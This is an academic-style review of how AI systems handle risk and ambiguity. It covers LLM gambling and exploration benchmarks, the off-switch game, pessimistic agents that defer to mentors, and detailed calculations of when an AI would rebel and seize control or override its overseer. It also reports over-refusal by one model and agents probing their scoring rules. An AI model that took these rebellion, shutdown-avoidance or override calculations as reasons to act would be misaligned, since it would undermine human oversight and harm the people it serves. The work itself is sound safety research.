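More is known about how recent models treat risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 and presented each choice 50 times. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, and GPT-4.1 was risk-averse because it was indifferent between the gamble and a sure 7.6 or so. GPT-5.1 was indifferent at about 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral.

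They also tested whether wording mattered, using 37 rewritten prompts and 31 added sentences that shouldn't affect the choice. The choices of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 was less stable. Its point of indifference moved by about 0.9 tokens even without the most extreme fifth of the variants. It also moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the choices were presented together or one at a time.

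Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are steadier because they increasingly calculate each option's expected value and choose the higher one. But this can't be all they do. When the gambles were in dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at stakes of $10 but valued a gamble with an average payout of $10 million at about 8 percent below that average. With the same increase in stakes, Claude Opus 5's valuations went from about 5 percent below the average to 15 percent below. Claude Opus 5 was also more cautious with tokens when choosing for a person than for itself.

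A model that calculates expected values has to assign a probability to each colour in Ellsberg's unknown urn. If it uses one half for each, the two urns are worth the same and the model is neutral towards ambiguity, unlike the small models in *Sparks of Rationality*. It could also do the calculation and still choose the known urn because people do. Results on known odds can't show which of these happens, and they differ on how cautious models are. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that some models were more risk-averse than people in a gambling task and others were less so.

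### Trying unfamiliar options

Bandit problems are a more demanding test than urns because the model has to risk a worse payoff to learn. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues described a bandit to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and had each model repeatedly choose an arm. Nearly every combination of model and prompt failed, often because the model stopped choosing the best arm early on and never returned to it. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it was prompted to reason step by step and given a summary of each arm's results.

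Thomas Schmied and colleagues looked for the causes in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), using Google's Gemma 2 models. The smallest model tended to repeat whichever action was most common in its history, even if that action gave low rewards. The largest mostly avoided this mistake but settled too soon on the best arm it had tried. When they told it to calculate an optimistic score for each arm, like UCB1's, its reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time. When its reasoning was correct, it still picked the arm with the best record 58 percent of the time and the arm with the highest score only 21 percent of the time. Further training with reinforcement learning made the models explore more.

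This greediness is poor evidence of ambiguity aversion, even though it looks like caution. An ambiguity-averse agent avoids the unfamiliar arm because it puts a low value on it, but the Gemma model had just given that arm the highest score when it chose another. Ambiguity aversion also doesn't explain why a model would repeat an action that it has often seen fail.

Lan Pan, Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson tested more open-ended exploration in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), using a game in which players combine elements, such as earth and water, to discover new ones. Most models did worse than people. The exception was OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. The other models chose mainly by uncertainty, favouring elements they had seldom tried, while people also considered how many further combinations an element might make possible. An agent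 that disliked ambiguity would have kept to the elements it knew.

Longer reasoning also seems to help in bandit problems. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), Ziyuan Zhang and colleagues found that models that reasoned first explored in much the same way as people when the payoffs were stable, but were worse than people at directing their exploration when the payoffs kept changing. All of these experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the results are better evidence of what causes poor exploration than of how well current models explore.

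### Asking before acting

A model that asks a question before it acts gets information, but this takes time and tries the user's patience. Researchers who study this often call a request "ambiguous" when it is unclear or incomplete, which is different from a choice with unknown odds.

In *QuestBench* (2025), Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang gave models problems that each lacked one necessary fact and asked them to pick the question that would supply it. The models did well on school mathematics but were right only 40 to 50 percent of the time on logic and planning. They often failed to pick the right question even for problems they could solve when given the missing fact.

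In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents programming tasks with details removed. Asking for the details improved the agents' performance by up to 74 percent, but the agents had trouble telling which tasks were incomplete. An agent that doesn't notice missing details has no reason to ask for them, even if it dislikes uncertainty.

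*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand et al., 2025) tested models on a version of the board game Battleship in which players could, between shots, ask a limited number of questions about where the ships were. Models often asked questions that revealed little. The researchers then added a Bayesian procedure that estimated how much each possible question would reveal and helped to choose the shots. With this help, Llama 4 Scout's win rate against people rose from 8 to 82 percent. The model hadn't changed, so its main weakness was in judging which questions and shots were worthwhile, not reluctance to ask.

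A model can also avoid uncertainty by declining to answer. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) told six models how it would score them. Under one rule, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best, yet the models refused only 6 to 42 percent of the time. Under another, a correct answer earned a point and a wrong one lost nothing, so answering was best, yet they still sometimes refused. These errors in both directions suggest that the models misjudged the incentives. By contrast, Mikaelson and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, refused very often in their tests, and they interpret this as extreme risk aversion.

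None of these experiments distinguishes a dislike of ambiguity from seeking an answer because it is useful. Bricet's proposed experiment could do so with models as subjects. It compares what subjects would pay for draws from an ambiguous bag and from a bag whose possible compositions are equally likely.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents involved in a July incident at the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly to want to understand how they were scored. This is information-seeking for a goal, because an agent trying to score well can use the scoring rules to choose better actions. Even a Bayesian agent with no dislike of unknown odds would value the rules for that reason. This explanation would not apply if the agents had sought the rules when they could no longer affect their score.

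### Training an attitude to uncertainty

In 2022, Grau-Moya and colleagues directly trained ambiguity aversion into small networks that chose between boxes of coloured marbles. Green marbles earned a point, red ones lost a point and white ones did nothing. They trained 20 agents on these colours alone. The agents learned to agree about familiar marbles but disagreed about new ones, so their disagreement was a sign that a choice was unfamiliar.

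The researchers then trained another network to make the final choice. It saw only the average value that the 20 agents gave each box and how much they disagreed, not the marbles themselves. Its training also included blue marbles, which were new to the 20 agents. The network later avoided boxes with yellow marbles, which none of the agents had seen, if blue marbles had lost points, and preferred those boxes if blue marbles had earned points. Its response to ambiguity depended on how unfamiliar things had turned out before, so the same method can produce an agent that avoids the unknown or one that seeks it.

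Recent work on language models has focused on risk. Ordinary training may already affect how models respond to it. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. Yet in tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, successive GPT models have become less risk-averse, so other changes, perhaps better calculation, must have had the opposite effect.

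Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making AI systems risk-averse on purpose, so that one with bad goals would prefer a small, reliable payment to a risky attempt to seize a great deal. As an example, it uses this utility function for wealth w in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

An agent with this utility values an even chance of $100 at about $38, so it would rather have $40 for sure. But it isn't ambiguity-averse. If it thinks the odds are even for both of Ellsberg's urns, it values a chance to win $100 from either at about $38.

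Risk aversion can still change how much the agent will pay for information. In the earlier choice between a sure $40 and a $100 bet on green, a risk-neutral agent that thinks the odds are even pays up to $20 to see the ball first. The agent with this utility function pays up to about $25.60, because looking gives it a chance at the $100 without the risk of ending up with nothing. If the 0.01 in the function were 0.05, it would pay only up to about $12.90, because money beyond $40 would add little to its utility. Strong enough risk aversion weakens the demand for information here, just as strong ambiguity aversion did.

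Developers can train models only on small gambles, so Forethought's proposal depends on whether the resulting risk aversion carries over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, using several methods to make Qwen3-8B risk-averse at low stakes. According to Forethought, the risk aversion carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. The choices were hypothetical, so the model's stated choices may differ from what it would actually do.

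In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models using a description of a character instead of examples of correct choices. They gave one copy of a model a prompt describing a risk-averse agent, then trained another copy to respond the same way without the prompt. They compared this with Zhang and colleagues' methods on two Qwen and two Gemma models, using questions in unfamiliar formats. On the Qwen models, the best versions of the new method produced the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the older methods. On the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. The philosopher Elliott Thornley is an author of both studies and of Forethought's proposal, so independent replications would be valuable.

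One of the unfamiliar formats replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely" and "unlikely". This is close to Ellsberg's problem, because such words leave the odds vague. But the test measured whether models stayed risk-averse when the odds were vague, not whether they would give something up to avoid the vagueness.

As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards in a separate set of questions. A model that became more short-sighted in practice would have less reason to explore, whatever its attitude to unknown odds.

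## Will an uncertainty-averse AI ask its human overseer?

The language models that failed to ask questions often hadn't noticed that anything was missing. An AI could also know that it is unsure what a person wants and act without asking. This matters most if the person might answer by switching it off. An AI with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

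### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. The machine is considering an action that has utility U for the person. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The person knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

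Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, later gave the example of an AI assistant that could book an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant thinks U, the booking's value to the user, is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking immediately is worth 10 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. If it asks, there is a 60 percent chance that the user will approve, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18.

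In general, the assistant compares two quantities:

value of asking = E[max(U, 0)]

value of not asking = max(E[U], 0)

As in Good's theorem, the first can't be smaller than the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, the machine never loses by waiting, and it gains if U could be either positive or negative. The gain shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. For example, if U is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, asking is worth 40.5 and booking immediately is worth 40. The machine gains nothing if the person's choice is unrelated to U, because being shut down then gives the machine no information about U.

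### Neth's objection

This argument assumes that the machine is a Bayesian agent. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) doubts that real AI systems will be Bayesian agents. Designers might want an AI that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, or one that doesn't assign precise probabilities when it has little evidence. Such agents sometimes refuse free information, as the maxmin agent did when a signal would have dilated its beliefs about a fair coin. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, so an advanced AI should allow for some chance that it will update wrongly. Neth argues that this possibility can also make it rational to refuse information.

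For ambiguity-averse agents, however, the objection fails in the original game. If Alice never makes a mistake and her answer takes effect automatically, the payoffs are:

| | Alice would like the hotel | Alice would dislike the hotel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Book immediately | U, a gain | U, a loss |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | U, a gain | 0 |

Asking does at least as well as the other options whatever Alice wants. An agent respects dominance if it never ranks such an option below the others. Maxmin, Choquet, smooth and multiplier agents all respect dominance, as do the usual models of risk aversion. For example, a maxmin assistant might think that U is spread evenly either from −40 to 60 or from −60 to 40. The worst-case expected value is −10 for booking, 0 for doing nothing and 8 for asking, so the assistant asks.

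A small complication is that booking and asking can tie under the maxmin rule. Suppose the assistant thinks that U is either certainly 5 or spread evenly from −40 to 60. Both options then have a worst-case value of 5, because Alice has no reason to veto the booking if U is certainly 5. A designer would have to add a rule that breaks such ties in favour of asking.

The objection is stronger if the assistant makes the final choice itself after hearing the answer, a distinction Neth draws in a footnote. But if Alice is infallible, the assistant will still do what she says, because booking is at least as good as doing nothing if she says yes, and no better if she says no. The assistant would refuse to ask only if it valued the answer stage by stage, like the agents in Li's model of partial information.

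Suppose one distribution gives Alice a 90 percent chance of liking the hotel, with a U of 10 if she does and −10 if she doesn't. Another gives her a 50 percent chance, with a U of 20 or −4. Booking without asking has an expected U of 8 under both, while asking first has an expected U of 9 under the first and 10 under the second. An assistant that takes the worst case at each stage combines the 50 percent chance of a yes from the second distribution with the gain of 10 from the first, although neither distribution allows that combination. It therefore values asking at 5 and books without asking.

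### What human error changes

The guarantee also depends on Alice never making mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula for the value of asking that works for any beliefs about U and any error rates:

P(good) × P(approves, if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(approves, if bad) × average loss

Suppose U is spread evenly from −10 to 90 and Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e. Asking is then worth

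0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e

Booking immediately is still worth 40. Neth points out that if the error rate is above about 1.2 percent, the assistant does better not to ask. Nearly all the loss from error comes from Alice refusing a hotel she would have liked.

A Bayesian assistant that puts the error rate at 1 percent values asking at 40.09, so it asks. A maxmin assistant that thinks the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5 percent values asking at 38.45, so it books the hotel.

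If the maxmin assistant makes the final choice itself, it would obey a refusal if it heard one. After a no, booking the hotel is worth about 11 on average if Alice's error rate is 5 percent, but −5 if the rate is zero. The worst case is then that Alice is right, so the assistant doesn't book. Before it asks, however, the worst case is that she often makes mistakes. It therefore expects to obey a refusal that, before asking, it thinks could well be wrong, so it avoids asking and would give up as much as 1.55 not to hear the answer. Here ambiguity aversion does lead to the refusal of information that Neth describes.

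A Bayesian assistant that estimates the error rate at 2 percent has the opposite fault. It is willing to hear Alice's answer, but it will book the hotel even if she says no, because the hotel is still worth about 2.8 on average after a refusal. Hearing the answer and then choosing is worth 40 to the assistant, while letting Alice decide is worth slightly less. Neth uses this case to show that an AI can be willing to learn but not to defer.

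Doubt about Alice's reliability favours acting without her, but ambiguity about what she wants can make an ambiguity-averse assistant more willing to ask. Suppose her error rate is known to be 2 percent, and U is spread evenly either from −10 to 90 or from −40 to 60. A Bayesian assistant that is 99 percent sure of the higher range values booking at 39.7 and asking at about 39.5, so it books. A maxmin assistant that considers both ranges possible values booking at 10 and asking at about 17.5, so it asks.

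The kind of mistake matters as well as how often it happens. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people mostly err when little is at stake. In their model, the chance that the person approves is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a higher β means a less reliable person. With U from −10 to 90 and β = 3, Alice would answer wrongly about 4 percent of the time, but asking would still be worth about 40.4 because her mistakes cost so little. A cautious assistant would therefore ask if it could rule out expensive mistakes, even if it couldn't rule out frequent ones. Some overseers are too unreliable for this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch.

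Neth accepts that an AI can reasonably overrule people who are probably wrong if it starts with sensible beliefs about what people want. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and they may find it just as hard to specify the right starting beliefs. Reducing human error wouldn't restore the guarantee, because at any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident AI will act without asking.

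Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as another limitation that the AI in their game can learn about U only from the person's decision. An AI with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. For the maxmin assistant that doubts Alice's reliability, a perfect record of her tastes would be worth 40.5, about 2 more than asking her.

### When each side knows something different

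An AI can have good reason not to ask even if the person reasons perfectly. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is meant for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

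| | Old code | New code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to approve only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The person can't see the code, so on each version they give the same answer for old and new code, and that answer is right for new code but wrong for old code.

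An ambiguity-averse AI might neither act nor ask. Suppose it has old code, thinks the chance of version 1.0 is between 20 and 80 percent, and expects its overseer to approve only if the version is 2.0. The worst-case value is −0.2 for running the code and −0.8 for asking, so under the maxmin rule the AI does nothing.

Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss to a person who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to ask when it knows everything the person knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the AI ask less. In a variant with three system versions, the AI asks about both kinds of code when the person can't tell version 1.0 from 1.1. A person who can tell them apart gives answers that suit one kind of code better but are wrong for the other kind on both versions. The AI therefore runs that other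 kind without asking.

### Preferences that don't settle the matter

People sometimes can't rank their options. Someone might prefer one hotel for its location and another for its price, with no fixed way of trading location against price. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) allows for this in its model. The person first sends the AI a list of choices they have made, which the AI uses to estimate what they value. The AI then acts, does nothing or defers to the person.

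When the person has several values that can conflict, the AI can rule out an option only if another dominates it. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person is rational and the AI is uncertain, no option dominates deferring. This is weaker than the original result because the AI may also be unable to rule out acting, in which case it is allowed to ask but doesn't have to. If the person makes mistakes and the AI is certain of their values, another option always dominates deferring.

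Benavoli and colleagues also consider a person who has one set of preferences but can't distinguish options that are nearly equal. Deferring to this person has two possible values. Under the stricter of their two criteria, the AI defers only if the lower value is at least as high as the values of acting and doing nothing. Under the looser one, only the higher value has to be. Deferring is therefore harder to justify when the AI compares options more cautiously.

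They also ran 1,000 simulations in which an AI learned from 30 noisy choices. An AI that kept only its best estimate of the person's values never deferred, while AIs that also estimated their own uncertainty sometimes did. In another version of their model, where asking carries a penalty, an AI that is certain of the person's values never asks, even if the person is perfectly rational. An uncertain AI may not ask either. In the hotel example with U from −10 to 90, any penalty above 0.5 would stop the assistant from asking an infallible Alice.

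### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that follows a version of the maxmin rule and can hand decisions over to a mentor, such as a human. It begins with a probability for each of many possible models of the world and of the mentor's behaviour, and updates them by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

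1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β.
2. It finds the plan with the highest worst-case value across those models, and calls this value Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value X of letting that mentor act in that world.
4. It draws a positive random number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, the mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise the agent follows its own plan.

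Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and four world-models have probabilities of 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent. A familiar plan is worth 0.5 under all of them. A new plan is worth 0.9 under the two most probable models and 0 under the others. With β at 0.95, the agent considers the first three models and prefers the familiar plan, so Y is 0.5. With β at 0.85, it considers only the first two and picks the new plan. A Bayesian agent would pick the new plan too, since it is worth 0.81 on average.

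If β is 0.95 and the randomly drawn models imply the mentor would get 0.8, the agent defers if Z is below 0.3. This happens 15 percent of the time if Z is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2. If every plan had a worst-case value of zero, the agent would certainly defer.

The agent defers because it is pessimistic only about its own plans. It judges them by their worst case but judges the mentor by a random draw from its beliefs. If it judged the mentor by the worst case too, a mentor whose actions it could predict exactly would never look better than the agent's own best plan, because the agent could follow the same plan itself. Cohen and Hutter added the mentor because pessimism discourages exploration.

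They prove that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, even though heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to choose heads more than half the time.

The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event, and imagine a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. The agent's observations can't rule this model out while the event hasn't happened. If the model is among those the agent considers, every plan that would immediately cause the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. If the agent's initial probability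 for this model is w, the probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

The agent may therefore need to be extremely pessimistic. If w is one in a million, the formula guarantees 99 percent safety only when β is at least 0.99999999, and at β = 0.95 it guarantees nothing. The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing a new kind of disaster might also avoid curing a disease for the first time.

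These results assume that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's true policy, that actual rewards always stay above some positive minimum, and that a computer can check, within set limits on time and memory, whether the event has happened. The mentor must also be trustworthy, because the theorem doesn't cover events that the mentor causes. The performance results hold only in the long run, and they set no limit on how long the agent might take to match the mentor or how often it might ask before then. Cohen and Hutter also have no practical algorithm for a powerful version of the agent, since the calculations are feasible only when its set of world-models is very simple.

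## Would AI systems seek control in order to shrink uncertainty?

Cohen and Hutter's agent deals with uncertainty by letting a person choose. But people are hard to predict too, and an AI that wanted a predictable world might prefer them to have fewer choices. The worry can be written as an argument:

1. An agent is less likely to achieve its goals if it can't predict what will happen.
2. Controlling its surroundings makes them more predictable.
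3. People are a large source of unpredictability, partly because they may decide to interfere with the agent or switch it off.
4. A sufficiently capable agent could limit what people do.
5. So a sufficiently capable agent has a reason to limit what people do.

A Bayesian agent, which isn't ambiguity averse, also finds a predictable world easier to plan in, so the argument that AI systems have a reason to seek control doesn't depend on ambiguity aversion. The argument establishes only that this reason exists, and other reasons could outweigh it.

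The premises also have exceptions. Unpredictable events matter to an agent only if they affect its goals. An AI that calculates digits of π has no reason to care who wins an election unless the winner might cut off its electricity. People also make the world more predictable by maintaining power grids and enforcing contracts. Trying to take control is itself risky, so it may increase uncertainty before it reduces any.

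### Simplifying the world

In 2016 Sotala proposed that simplifying the environment is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with almost any other goal. Acquiring resources is a standard example of such a goal. If these goals exist, people could predict some of what an advanced AI will do without knowing its ultimate goal.

Sotala's reason is that an agent needs less computation to plan in a simpler world. A system is harder to predict when more of its parts interact. Go, for example, is harder than chess because it has more possible moves and because a single stone can change the whole game. Humans simplify their surroundings by constructing buildings with stable indoor conditions and by buying insurance that they know will cost them money on average. Sotala suggested that a dislike of ambiguity might have evolved because it encourages such behaviour.

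A commenter replied that ordinary risk aversion explains insurance and the preference for the status quo, and that habits and conventions are just ways of saving effort. Sotala agreed that these were good points. These points weaken the evidence for a separate drive to simplify, but an AI that simplified the world only to save effort could still restrict people. It would have less reason to go to extremes, since it would stop when further simplification took more effort than it saved.

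Sotala also gave counterexamples. A Go player who is losing may complicate the game, hoping that the opponent will make a mistake. An AI that coped with complexity better than its rivals would gain by preserving it, and might add complexity to hide its plans. It is also unclear whether taking over the world would simplify it. An AI can learn how the present world works from existing human research, whereas a destructive takeover could create conditions that nobody has studied. People often make life more predictable by adding things, such as houses and insurance contracts, rather than removing them.

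As a defence, Sotala suggested measures that would make people's response to a takeover much harder to model. An AI might have to disable these measures first, which would alert people to its plans. The measures would work best if they made rebellion, but not ordinary cooperation, less predictable.

### When the odds of success are unclear

Suppose an AI's current arrangement with people is worth 6 if it goes well, and seizing control is worth 10 if it succeeds. Failure is worth 0 in both cases. The table compares a maxmin agent with a Bayesian agent that uses the midpoint of each range.

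| Option | Chance of success | Value to the maxmin agent | Value to the Bayesian agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the status quo | 50% to 95% | 3 | 4.35 |
| Untried bid for control | 10% to 80% | 1 | 4.5 |
| Better understood bid | 35% to 45% | 3.5 | 4 |
| Reliable bid | 90% to 100% | 9 | 9.5 |

If the only way to seize control is untried, the Bayesian agent attempts it and the maxmin agent stays with the status quo. If a reliable way exists, both agents use it, and the maxmin agent gains 6 by doing so, compared with 5.15 for the Bayesian agent. Ambiguity aversion therefore discourages seizing control by untried means but increases the incentive to do so when a reliable way exists.

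A maxmin agent may bid for control even when the bid is unreliable. It accepts the better understood bid, which the Bayesian agent rejects, because the worst that people might do under the status quo is worse for it than the worst case of a gamble whose odds it roughly knows. By studying or simulating a takeover, an AI might narrow the range of its estimated chances of success without raising their average.

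People can narrow the range of probabilities that the status quo goes well. If a binding commitment raised the lowest probability to 95 percent, the maxmin agent would value the status quo at 5.7 and turn down the better understood bid, but it would still take the reliable one.

### Takeover to prevent a catastrophe

Forethought's case for making AIs risk-averse includes a detailed treatment of whether such an AI would seize control to make itself safer. The AI again has the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w). If it rebels, it has a 50 percent chance of gaining almost unlimited wealth and otherwise gets nothing. If it cooperates, people promise to pay it, and it thinks there is a 51 percent chance that they will keep their word. A payment of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Its utility can never exceed 1, so unlimited wealth is worth only slightly more to it than $394. In general,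 a large enough payment will work if

P(payment, if it cooperates) > P(success, if it rebels)

But an agent like this cares a great deal about avoiding very bad outcomes, and a successful takeover might let it rule them out. In Forethought's example, the AI wants blue paperclips and no red ones, and its utility depends on the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red. Each dollar lets it make one blue paperclip or prevent one red one. If the AI cooperates, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that produces 2,000 red paperclips. Rebelling cuts that chance to 10 percent, because a successful rebellion would prevent the catastrophe.

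The AI still cooperates, because if it gets paid it can make 394 blue paperclips to offset some of the red ones. With this utility function, the offset makes a catastrophe only about 2 percent as bad. If the AI cooperates, it faces a 9.8 percent chance of a catastrophe without payment and a 10.2 percent chance of one with payment. It treats a 10.2 percent chance of the offset catastrophe like about a 0.2 percent chance of the full one, so the total is just under the 10 percent it would face if it rebelled.

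The result depends on the payment still being useful during a catastrophe and on what the AI values. Forethought warns that a risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of an even worse fate. It advises developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximizing welfare, and to make AIs also respect rules and instructions.

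### Takeover to make the long run less variable

A second objection is closer to the argument from unpredictability. When an AI spends its payment on paperclips, it slightly changes where people are and when they conceive children. Different people are then born, who buy different products and found different companies, so the number of paperclips in the distant future could vary widely. A risk-averse AI dislikes that variance, and it would be much less exposed to these effects if it had taken over the world.

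Forethought finds that long-run variance hardly changes how much people would have to pay an AI to cooperate. Suppose a successful rebellion would let the AI make 1,000 paperclips. People would have to pay it enough for 392.95 paperclips if there were no long-run variance, and enough for 393.18 if the variance were unlimited. The difference is so small because a failed rebellion leaves the AI exposed to the same variance. Its chance of being both exposed and unpaid is 50 percent if it rebels and 49 percent if it cooperates.

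This calculation assumes that the future is equally variable after cooperation and after a failed rebellion, and it is very sensitive to that assumption. Suppose the number of paperclips follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 after a failed rebellion. If the standard deviation after cooperation were above about 1,000.2, no payment would be enough. If the AI were 99 percent sure of being paid, the limit would be about 1,038. If cooperation instead made the future less variable than a failed rebellion would, a smaller payment would be enough. So the calculation suggests that a general dislike of variance is a weak motive for takeover, but it can't rule out this motive for an AI that expects human decisions to make the future even slightly more variable after cooperation than after a failed rebellion.

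Forethought accepts that payments won't deter an AI that is nearly certain a rebellion would succeed, unless the AI is even more certain of being paid. But Forethought argues that weaker AIs will come first, and that people could pay them to reveal their real goals and help make later systems safe.

### Replacing known odds with unknown ones

Forethought's calculations give the AI a single probability for each outcome. A maxmin agent with the same utility function would compare the lowest probability of payment with the lowest probability of a successful rebellion. This can make its cooperation much cheaper or impossible to buy, even if the midpoints are still 51 and 50 percent:

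| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Payment needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 51% | 10% to 90% | $22 |
| 40% to 62% | 50% | No payment is enough |

A Bayesian agent that used the midpoints would need about $394 in all three cases. Ambiguity aversion favours cooperation if people have paid AIs reliably for years and no AI has tried to take over. Forethought recommends building that kind of record, though for other reasons. Promises of payment in the distant future are less likely to work, because society might change radically before the money is due.

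Forethought's reply about long-run variance still works fairly well under ambiguity. The figure of 393.18 holds for any distribution of long-run effects, so the AI doesn't need to know which distribution is correct, provided that the same range of possibilities applies after cooperation and after a failed rebellion.

The reply about catastrophe is more fragile. Ambiguity about the probability of a catastrophe makes little difference, because the same worst case applies whether the AI cooperates or rebels, but ambiguity about whether money would help in a catastrophe matters much more. Suppose the AI is 99 percent sure of being paid, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, and a rebellion has an even chance of success. A Bayesian agent that sees a 10 percent chance that the payment will be useless in a catastrophe treats cooperation like a 2.5 percent chance of the full catastrophe. Rebelling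 would carry a 10 percent chance, so it cooperates. A maxmin agent that can't rule out that the payment will be useless treats cooperation like a 20 percent chance of the full catastrophe, so it rebels.

The AI would rebel even if its chance of success might be as low as 10 percent, because that would still cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 18 percent. This assumes a failed rebellion does no further harm. If failure would raise the chance of catastrophe to 25 percent, rebelling would carry a 22.5 percent chance of catastrophe in the worst case, and the AI would cooperate.

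Training might also teach an AI to be risk-averse when the odds are clear, as at a roulette table, but not when they are unclear, as when it considers rebelling. To address this, Forethought proposes paying AIs during ordinary training, with payments set so that the choices that earn the most reward also maximize the desired utility function on average. Developers could do this without knowing the AI's probability estimates. Because the method rewards choices that do well under the training environment's true odds, it could teach risk aversion when the odds are unclear without teaching the AI to prefer known odds.

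### Why a useful thing may not be worth pursuing

Philosophers have questioned whether an agent will seek control just because control would help it. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates three claims about things like power. The weakest is that they would help agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents are likely to pursue them. The argument for existential risk needs the strongest claim, that agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently end humanity's control of its future.

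Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the same point about agents with several goals. The argument from unpredictability similarly gives an agent a reason to want a more predictable world, but doesn't show that the agent will restrict people to get one, or how far it will go. The IC2 agents that stopped moving objects had no other goals to weigh against reducing uncertainty.

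Thorstad also objects that formal arguments for power-seeking often assume little about what designers will do and consider agents with no moral motivation. Existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, so he thinks anyone who expects advanced systems to lack moral understanding has to argue for it. But an agent can understand that something is wrong and still do it, and Thorstad treats motivation as a separate question. His objections do more to shift the burden of proof than to show that AI systems will be safe.

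### A bias towards leaving less to chance

Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were random. He gives every possible outcome a random desirability and lets the agent choose the act with the highest expected utility. Between any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, however, it is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance, if the desirabilities follow a bell curve and each act leads to its own distinct outcomes. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by

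√(sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes)

This is 1 for an act with a certain outcome, 0.71 for an act with two equally likely outcomes, and 0.5 for an act with four. If those were the agent's only options, it would choose them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent. The agent doesn't have to dislike uncertainty to choose the certain act most often. That act's value depends on a single outcome, while the act with four outcomes averages good and bad together, so the certain act is the most likely to be the best of the three and also the most likely to be the worst.

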